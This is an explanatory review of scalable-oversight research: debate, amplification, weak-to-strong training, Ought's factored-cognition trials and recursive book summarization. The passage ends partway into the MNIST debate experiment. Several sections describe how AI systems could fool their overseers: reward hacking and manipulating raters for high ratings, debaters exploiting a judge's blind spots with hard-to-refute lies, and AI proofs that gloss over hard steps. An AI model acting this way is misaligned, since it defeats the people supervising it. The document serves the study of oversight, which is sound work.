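# Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision: early promises and experimental results

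## The problem of supervising AI that knows more than its supervisor

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let a person or a weaker AI model judge or train an AI system whose work they cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed three of the best-known methods between 2018 and 2023: debate, amplification, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. All three respond to a weakness in how companies train language models.

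Companies shape a language model's behaviour largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rated highly. Because human time is expensive, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings and score most of the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as very effective when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If they rate bad answers highly, training makes the model more likely to give bad answers.

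Suppose raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct. They will rate both the same, so if the convincing wrong answer is easier to produce, training will favour it and the ratings will not reveal the error. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a hypothetical developer who wants a system to benefit society in the long run, cannot measure that, and trains it on user satisfaction instead. Such a system may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

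This risk depends on the task. People can label images themselves, and a model can learn to imitate the labels. They cannot make a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can recognize a good one, so ratings still work. The problem arises with tasks that people can neither perform nor judge. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of economic policy and transit system design, where the real outcome may take ten years to appear, which is too long to wait for training data.

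### A proof that looks right

Mathematical proof is a good test case because a proof is either valid or invalid, but it can be very hard to tell which. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first thought the model's proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. A hired rater with only a few hours to check the proof would probably have done no better.

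For the next round, the organisers recruited 30 expert mathematicians to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems, with at least two referees per solution. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report a recurring complaint that the solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. A reader who checked only a few lines of such a proof would mostly find sound ones.

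Models have improved quickly since then. On the third batch, whose solutions came out in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right and a system called ProofCouncil got nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The organisers still needed two or three referees per submission. Better models also produce more to check. That same month, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts offering full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a hostile account of the release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that human attention is finite and cannot keep up with that volume of work.

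Mathematics has a way around this problem that most fields lack. Someone can rewrite a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes how a reviewer recommended formalizing a proof, and how doing so showed exactly where the argument stopped. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count complete Lean certificates for 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release.

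Even so, a person must confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured how much material people had to check for ten results that OpenAI had published with Lean certificates in August. The machine-checked proofs took up 20.6 megabytes. The statements that needed human audit took up only 55.6 kilobytes, but they contained 218 custom definitions. Four weeks after publication, experts still disagreed about whether one of the ten formalisations meant what it was claimed to mean.

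No such checker exists for most of what people want from AI. Burns and colleagues picture an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its users will want to know whether the code follows their intentions and is safe to run, and whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, but human raters could not reliably label any of this.

### Three proposals and their vocabulary

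In *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides who won, and training rewards each system for winning. The hope is that a person who could never find a flaw alone will recognise it once an opponent points to it.

Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification in October 2018. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving the parts to copies of a model, and the model then learns to imitate the combined result. The next round uses copies of the improved model, so the questions can be harder.

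Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues proposed in December 2023, gives the supervisor no help. It trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, including the incorrect ones. The hope is that the labels will draw out what the strong model already knows, so that it outperforms its supervisor instead of copying the mistakes.

In experiments on these schemes, the judge is the person or weaker model that decides who won or which answer is right. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions, but no opponent replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the idea to Michael and colleagues in 2023, and observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a consultancy. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the right answer half the time and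 a wrong one otherwise. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

Researchers also have to create a difference in ability between the judge and the debaters. This was hard in 2018, when AI systems were worse than people at most things. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters a source that the judge could not see. This creates an information gap, in which the debaters know more than the judge but don't have to reason better. A test has a capability gap when everyone sees the same material and the debaters are more capable than the judge.

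Researchers disagree about which gap better resembles the future. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that hiding a text from the judge is an artificial limit, and that advanced systems will probably also surpass people in reasoning, creativity and much else. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests instead that an AI system's advantage may lie less in computation than in facts about the world that people have not learned. That would only partly justify using an information gap in experiments. In Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tests, a tool confirms that a debater's quotation occurs in the article, but a judge has no comparable tool for most of what a model has learned in training.

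### Theorem, hypothesis and hope

The people behind these schemes made claims of very different strength, and a fair score holds each claim to its own terms.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect players, before a judge who reliably carries out quick calculations, can settle far more problems than the judge could check alone. Experiments with human judges cannot refute this theorem, but they can show that real judges and debaters do not meet its assumptions. The paper itself describes its complexity arguments as "analogies only".

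The usefulness of debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." *AI safety via debate* offers this as a hypothesis, says that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and follows it with a long section headed "Reasons to worry". One worry is that people may believe whatever they already wanted to hear. Another is that honest debaters may forget during training how to expose a lie, which would make lying a winning strategy again. The paper also concedes that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

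"AI safety via debate" describes two debaters arguing over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the argument narrows until the judge has only one small inference to check. The paper anticipates that readers will be uneasy about this, and asks whether a debater might make a statement that sounds logical but hides a flaw the opponent misses. A debate that fails by ending in an honest admission of ignorance does no harm, whereas successful lies "could be disastrous".

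The other two proposals also rest on hypotheses. Amplification assumes that a person working with several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues thought this likely for complex real-world tasks but left a convincing demonstration to future work. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, wrote that amplification should be able to match other ways of building AI if people can always break a task they cannot do into easier ones, which is a demanding condition. Weak-to-strong training assumes that a strong model already has a good internal grasp of the task, so that poor labels are enough to bring it out. Burns and colleagues offered their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice yet.

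In December 2022, Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating work is easier than producing it in a great many domains, probably including alignment research. He cautioned that work an adversary has built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and that if reviewers dare not run suspect code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. In July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, Leike and Ilya Sutskever set the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise success.

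That deadline falls in July 2027. The plan also included searches for misbehaviour and work on models' internals, so a disappointing debate experiment counts against only part of it. In a recorded talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described the proposals for scalable oversight as ideas at that stage and said that nobody really knew how well they worked.

It is harder to tell whether a hypothesis has failed than whether a deadline was missed, because a hypothesis's failures are easier to explain away. The debate hypothesis is about debaters who play close to their best before a judge who can follow them, so an honest debater who plays badly and loses doesn't refute it. But if its defenders can blame every failure on a weak debater or a poor judge, the hypothesis predicts nothing. The remedy is to say beforehand what would count as failure, and Irving and colleagues did so in at least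 one respect. They wrote that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate. Experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

### What a fair test needs

Methods for supervising AI on questions that nobody can yet answer have to be tested on questions with known answers. Experimenters therefore withhold the answers from the judge and use them only for scoring. They take questions from existing datasets or, in a design called sandwiching, compare non-experts working with a model against experts. Irving and colleagues also warned against training the judge together with the debaters, since that would build in knowledge of the truth that debate should make unnecessary.

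Another problem with using questions that have known answers is that the judge may know them too. A judge who is right after the debate may have been right before it, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls for recording what judges believe beforehand.

The judge must also be weaker than the system it supervises. When the same model is both judge and debater, the experiment tests whether a model can improve its own answers by arguing with itself. Kenton and colleagues consider that question reasonable but less relevant to oversight.

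Whether debate appears to help also often depends on the baseline. If, for example, a judge gets 75% of questions right alone, 65% after a consultancy and 75% after a debate, debate beats consultancy by ten points but does not improve on the judge working alone. Consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser, assigned a side by coin toss, argues for a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues, who use this design, point out the weakness and explain that the coin toss represents the worst case of training on human feedback, where raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

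A judge working alone is a harder baseline to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with both consultancy and a judge who sees only the answer. A ceiling is also useful, such as the performance of a judge who can read the hidden article or of a strong model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues report the fraction of the gap between a baseline and such a ceiling that their methods close, which they call the performance gap recovered.

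Debate's theoretical guarantees apply to debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues, like the researchers whose work they extended, instead prompted existing models to argue and measured how often the judge got the answer right. They consider this a sensible first step before anyone pays for the training, but not direct evidence about debate as a training method.

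## Amplification: building answers from smaller questions

Amplification rests on the idea that someone who can't answer a hard question may still know which easier questions would help. The first amplification experiment trained a model from start to finish, whereas some debate experiments only prompted existing models to argue.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for the person working with several copies of the model. The person reads a question, asks a fixed number of subquestions, seeing the model's answer to each before asking the next, and then answers the original question. The model then learns to predict that answer from the question alone.

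At first the model's answers are random, so the person gets no help, and the model learns to answer only questions the person could answer alone. The person can then use the model's answers to these simple questions to answer harder ones. With the model's help, the person answers slightly better than the model does alone, and the model keeps learning to match those better answers. If all goes well, the final model's answers approximate those of an enormous team of people who each handle a small part of the question.

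A small example of one of the paper's tasks uses a table that sends each number from 1 to 8 to another number: 1 goes to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 8, and 8 back to 1. The person can look up single steps in the table and wants a model that can find where a number leads after many steps.

In round one, the question is where 1 leads after two steps. The person looks up 1 and gets 3, looks up 3 and gets 5, and answers 5. After training on many such questions, with different tables and starting numbers, the model can answer two-step questions itself.

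In round two, the question is where 1 leads after four steps. The person asks the model where 1 leads after two steps, and it answers 5. The person then asks where 5 leads after two steps, gets 7, and answers 7. The model trains on answers like this until it can do four steps at once. If σᵏ(x) is the place that x reaches after k steps, the person uses the rule σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra lookup when the number of steps is odd. Each round doubles the number of steps the model can do at once, up to 63 in the fifth round, without making the person's job harder.

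Errors build up, though. If the model gets 95% of two-step questions right, a person who relies on two of its answers will be right only about 90% of the time, and the model will learn the mistakes along with the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this. At each level, the person's stand-in, working with the model, was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down.

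In practice, training runs continuously instead of in separate rounds, and it needs far more examples than a person could produce. A second model therefore learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it generates the training data. This model needs relatively few human examples because it only has to learn those two steps.

The person's values enter when they combine the answers to the subquestions. To compare two designs for a transit system, a person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and then decide how much extra cost a more reliable service is worth. No outside score defines the right trade-off, so the model has to learn it from how the person weighs the answers. Debate has a similar recursive structure, except that a debater committed to an overall answer handles the subquestions.

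### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The table shows how many times they called that program during training.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k steps? | Do half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
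| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on other variables? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
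| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

They compared this with ordinary supervised learning on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting questions shown in the table. Amplification still trained the model on a huge number of questions, but other models produced the answers, so it would need much less of an expert's time.

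This shows that the loop can be stable even when a model learns from its own partial answers with no outside check. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because anyone who can write the program that splits the questions already has a slow method for solving the task.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. Their training questions also covered every subquestion from the start. For a real task, the designers would have to work out which subquestions might come up and train the model on those too.

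They were optimistic about real tasks mainly because the method works even if splitting up a task improves results only slightly. If ten copies of a model do 10% better than one, the model can learn from them, even though using ten copies is inefficient. The copies can work one after another, so a task doesn't need to have parts that can run in parallel. Human organisations also often outperform individuals despite career concerns and rivalries, which the copies don't have.

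### Ought's tests with people

The hand-written program had left open whether people can solve a hard problem together when each sees only a small part of it. Ought, a donor-funded research organisation, studied this question under the name "factored cognition".

Early trials of amplification went slowly. In one series, participants from OpenAI and similar organisations answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, by splitting them into subquestions, usually with 90 seconds per piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. In another series, participants took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles, each spending ten minutes before passing on their notes. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four.

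Ought called these trials exploratory and drew few conclusions from them. Some relay participants could not have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from splitting the work. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve the reading questions reliably with more practice and time, but it suspected that the trials had not yet reached the central difficulty of the problem.

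Ought published its most careful test in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Ought wanted to know whether people could tell a good argument from a bad one if each person saw only one step. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then made the best case for the claim, true or not, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to rebut it.

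These claim trees came in three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations, and a judge saw either one subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims. At least four people judged each step, and the whole argument failed if any step was weak in their pooled judgement.

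Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, a precision of 0.91. But it missed the other 14 true claims, so its recall, the share of true claims it accepted, was only 0.42. It was right about 34 of the 49 claims, an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

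These results use the method's best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data. One setting determines which judge's opinion counts when judges disagree, from the most sceptical to the most trusting. The other is how likely that judge must think a step is to be sound for it to pass. The figures above use roughly the most sceptical judge and pass a step if that judge gave it more than a 23% chance of being sound. With the median judge and a 75% threshold, precision fell to 0.60, recall to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.55. The results changed so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

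The extra layer made little difference, which is more worrying for amplification because it needs deeper trees to handle harder questions. Accuracy was 0.65 at depth 1, and Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly. These trees may have been too small for the added depth to improve accuracy.

Some errors suggest why splitting claims is hard. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges missed that the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutter couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review says that the excitement wasn't about politics.

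The test was also biased in the method's favor, because Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the trees and were told to pick claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Ought acknowledged this, but noted that the mixed results suggest the staff hadn't ended up with an easy set of claims.

### Summarizing books from the bottom up

OpenAI tried splitting up a task that takes a person many hours, summarizing a whole book. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to do this, mostly with novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could take in only about 2,000 tokens (short words or pieces of words) at a time.

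A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model summaries at individual steps, and their choices were used to train the model by reinforcement learning. These people compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so they could supervise the work without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting feedback on whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

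For the final test, OpenAI used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on over 5% of its summaries and 5 on over 15%. OpenAI described a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. The model's average rating was still well below that of the human summaries, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

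Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any single step, because mistakes accumulated from one level of summaries to the next. Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, which the wider chapter shows is for a dance. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about mystery novels, where a detail may not matter until much later, and about feelings that build through hints too small to be included in any one chapter's summary.

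Feedback at the higher levels didn't seem to help. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. This is disappointing for oversight, since people most need help with judging at the top of the tree. Wu and colleagues suspected that accumulated errors and their improvised training schedule contributed to these results.

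Even so, this is better evidence for decomposition as supervision than the algorithmic tasks or the film reviews provide. People trained a model on a task too long for them to check directly, and readers who knew the books confirmed that some of the results were good. The main limitation is that a program split every book in the same mechanical way, so nobody had to work out how to divide the problem. Wu and colleagues also never trained the model to summarize a whole book in one step, as full amplification would require.

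They described their method as a case of both amplification and recursive reward modelling, a related proposal from Leike and colleagues in 2018. In recursive reward modelling, the helpers mainly help the person judge an answer. Someone comparing two summaries of a novel, for example, could read model-written chapter summaries instead of the book. The person's verdicts train a reward model, which is used to train the system on the harder task, and that system can then help people judge something harder still. OpenAI later said that its work on training models to help people give feedback began with recursive reward modelling and debate.

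### Can hard problems be split?

None of these experiments settles whether the most important problems can be split into smaller questions, and critics have argued since 2018 that many cannot.

Part of their case is that a tree of people could produce an answer that none of them understands. Suppose each person knows arithmetic and works for a single day, which is long enough to learn some algebra but not calculus. Together they have to design a new way to train neural networks that depends on calculus. They might still succeed as a computer does, through a vast number of small steps that mean nothing to the people performing them. But then nobody in the tree could tell a safe design from a dangerous one, so their good intentions would have no effect on the result.

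Defenders of amplification accept that a system built from well-behaved parts may still behave badly. They argue that the danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as an intense search for whatever wins approval. If developers start with weak models that don't optimise in these ways, and combine them without introducing such optimisation, the larger system should stay safe as it grows more capable. This argument is coherent, but it assumes that difficult thinking can be divided up without such a search, which is the point in dispute.

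It also assumes that the model can imitate the tree well enough. Critics doubt that a slightly inaccurate copy of a trustworthy person is still trustworthy, and suspect that a model able to imitate people very closely would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Defenders reply that the copies can be much less competent than the originals as long as their mistakes are harmless. They concede that checking for harmful mistakes requires further tools, which are themselves hard to build.

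Another objection is that some work requires people to understand much of the whole. Ten engineers can design a better product than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until each has that understanding. If a hundred people replaced them, each with a tenth of the time, the project would probably fail. For example, a fault in a sensor may be easiest to fix in the software, but only someone who understands both will notice this. Large trees may also favour striking answers over true ones, because people pass striking answers upwards, and can contain flaws that nobody looking at one part will find.

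Defenders reply that copies of a model are very different from employees. The copies can share one goal, and designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy. The scale also differs. If each question leads to two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, and we can learn little about a group that size from human organisations. Critics answer that organisations usually get worse as they grow, and that the hope that this trend reverses at some enormous size could be used to defend almost any scheme.

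Ought's early trials count somewhat against the defenders here. The participants had no obvious reason to work against each other, and splitting still made them far slower, so conflicting interests can't be the only problem with organisations. But slowness alone doesn't refute amplification, which needs splitting to help only a little and can use as many copies of the model as the developer can afford. It would be more damaging to find an important kind of question on which a person with many helpers does no better than the model alone. Some work divides very well, as production lines show, but a general method of supervision also has to handle work that doesn't. One essential part that is hard to split can spoil the whole answer.

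### From experiments to products

Ought stopped its experiments on evaluating arguments at the end of 2019 and turned to building Elicit, a tool first for making forecasts and later for reviewing scientific literature. Ought still described Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition, because it supervises the reasoning process rather than only the outcome. Ought's *Updates* list a software library and tutorial for splitting tasks among language models, and report that Elicit had become a separate company with $9 million in venture funding.

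The experiments with people had no clear ending. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) had presented them as a way to learn whether amplification, debate and related methods were viable. Wei Dai later asked in a comment on the post whether this had been the last update, since the results did not seem very conclusive, and what that implied for such methods, but nobody replied there.

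Splitting a task can also make a model more accurate, which is different from helping a person supervise it. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. On the simplest ones, it got 66% right when it worked through the steps and 15% when it had to answer at once. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and 2%. Anyone with a calculator could have checked the answers, so the gain is little evidence that splitting tasks helps people supervise work they can't check. Working in steps barely helped on harder word problems with five choices each, where GPT-3 scored about 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the worked examples left out the difficult part, which was deciding what to calculate.

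## Debate: what the 2018 theory promised

Amplification relies on a person to think of useful subquestions, while debate leaves that to an opponent, who gains by finding the most damaging one. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they supported it with a theorem about how much a limited judge can learn from two perfect debaters.

### The rules of the game

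The two debaters, Alice and Bob, may give the same answer, and they can make only a limited number of statements. The judge picks a winner using an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from leaving the other's mistakes unchallenged. After training, users can take a debater's first answer and skip the debate.

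Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt certain after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one debater can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska.

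The full case for a vacation destination would cover weather, beaches, cost and every possible reply on each point, which is too much to read. A debate follows a single line through that tree of arguments, which the two opponents choose by attacking each other's weakest points. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can see who won the game. If both players are strong, the result is evidence about the move.

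All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, each debater's best strategy should be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues also hoped that ordinary training would lead debaters to adopt this strategy and keep it, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained without safety measures.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. For a question of length n, a method that takes n² steps (polynomial growth) is usually practical, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps (exponential growth) quickly becomes impractical as n grows. When n = 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second takes more than 10³⁰.

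P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a proposed group by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

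PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins from a given Go position when the number of turns is limited. A computer can try every line of play one after another and store only the current one, so it needs little memory even though the search may take exponentially long.

P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most computer scientists think the three are different, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. If P and PSPACE were equal, the judge could in theory solve every problem in PSPACE without the debaters.

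Each alternating move by the debaters extends what the judge can settle to the next complexity class. With no debaters, the judge can settle only problems in P. If Alice can offer evidence, the judge can also settle problems in NP, because Alice finds the 300 friends and the judge checks them.

Now suppose Alice claims that the largest such group on Facebook has 300 people. Her list shows that a group of 300 exists, but nobody knows a short proof that no larger one does. Bob wins if he can list 301 people who are all friends with each other, so the judge still only has to check lists. If a perfect opponent can't produce such a list, Alice's claim must be true.

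In symbols, H is the judge's checking procedure, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Irving and colleagues set out the progression in this way, matching each level to a kind of machine learning:

| Moves | What perfect play decides | Class | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning: the model copies the judge's answers |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning: the model looks for something the judge will approve |
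| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A game of two moves |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | A game of n moves |
| Polynomial in the length of q | The same form, with more moves for longer questions | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that perfect play in a debate with polynomially many moves gives the right answer.

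The proof takes two lines because it relies on a textbook result. Any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a statement of the form "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ …", ending in a condition that is easy to check. Alice chooses the values after each "there is", Bob chooses those after each "for every", and the judge checks the final condition. If both play optimally, Alice wins if the statement is true and Bob wins if it is false.

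An example shows why the rewriting always works. Suppose Alice claims that a program will answer "yes" after a trillion steps. She writes down what the computer's memory will contain halfway through. Bob picks the half of the computation he thinks is wrong, and Alice writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half. After about 40 rounds of this, they disagree about only one step, which the judge can check. The memory has to be small enough to write down, which is why the result concerns limited memory rather than limited time.

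*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics of debate, in which all-powerful provers convince a polynomial-time judge, back to 1981 work on "alternating" computers. Irving and colleagues contributed the idea of treating the players as AI systems in training and the judge as a person supervising them.

For purely mathematical problems, one debater would be enough. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge who asks random questions can verify any answer in PSPACE using a single untrusted prover, with only a tiny chance of error. But that method needs a precise mathematical description of the problem, so it fails when the problem includes human judgements that one can ask for but can't write as a formula, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Two competing provers can handle such problems,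 which is a good reason to have an opponent.

### Counting primes

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can check a huge calculation. There are 25 primes up to 100, with 15 in the lower half of the range and 10 in the upper half. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must say how many lie in each half, and her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. If she says 15 and 11, Bob picks the upper half. Alice then splits that range the same way, and Bob again picks the part with the error.

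| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 76–88 | 3 | 2 |
| 83–88 | 2 | 1 |
| 86–88 | 1 | 0 |
| 86–87 | 1 | 0 |
| 87 | 1 | 0 |

After seven choices, Alice is left claiming that 87 is prime. The judge finds that 87 is 3 × 29, so Bob wins. The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but Bob would have picked whichever count included it. If she had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

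Each doubling of the range adds only one choice. Counting the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would take about 300 choices and one final check.

### What the theorem assumes

The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power. Alice must know the count to state it, and Bob must know the true counts to see which half is wrong. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps to count the primes up to 2ⁿ, so counting those up to 2³⁰⁰ would take about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, which no computer could carry out. With real debaters, a liar may be able to make an argument whose flaw the opponent can't find.

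The theory assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. This is a strong assumption because the debaters decide which question the judge ends up answering. Suppose a judge can correctly classify every number up to 100 as prime or not prime, except 87, which he thinks is prime. He is right 99% of the time, but Alice can fool him every time by counting 87 as her extra prime. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well he will do against a debater who knows which questions he gets wrong.

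In the theorem, the designer can also choose the judge's procedure to suit the problem. A developer who hires human judges is limited by their judgement. Training and instructions can improve it, but there may be no instructions that turn "which immigration policy is better?" into a series of checks as reliable as testing whether a number is prime.

The theory assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which no real system will do. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly perfect debaters would also be honest, but called this "far from a solid argument". Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, had worked very well for Go and chess, but they knew of no theory guaranteeing that it would find the best strategy in a debate. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other can't refute.

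Randomness is also a problem for debate. Suppose Alice claims that a thousand coin flips will all come up heads. Bob can challenge any flip, but heads is plausible for each one, so halving the sequence never shows that the whole claim is absurd. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical systems could learn to play that version, and they left finding a more natural one as an open problem.

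Because of these gaps, they offered the complexity results only as analogies and did not expect any practical learning method to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded from the theorem that the judge's limits need not limit the system, so long as developers can train the debaters well enough.

Later work further reduced how much the theoretical judge has to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of a million elementary operations, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to locate the disputed operation and three to check it. This result still assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, and a person would need to understand what the disputed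 step means before checking it.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it on pixels chosen at random from the digit, not the background. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

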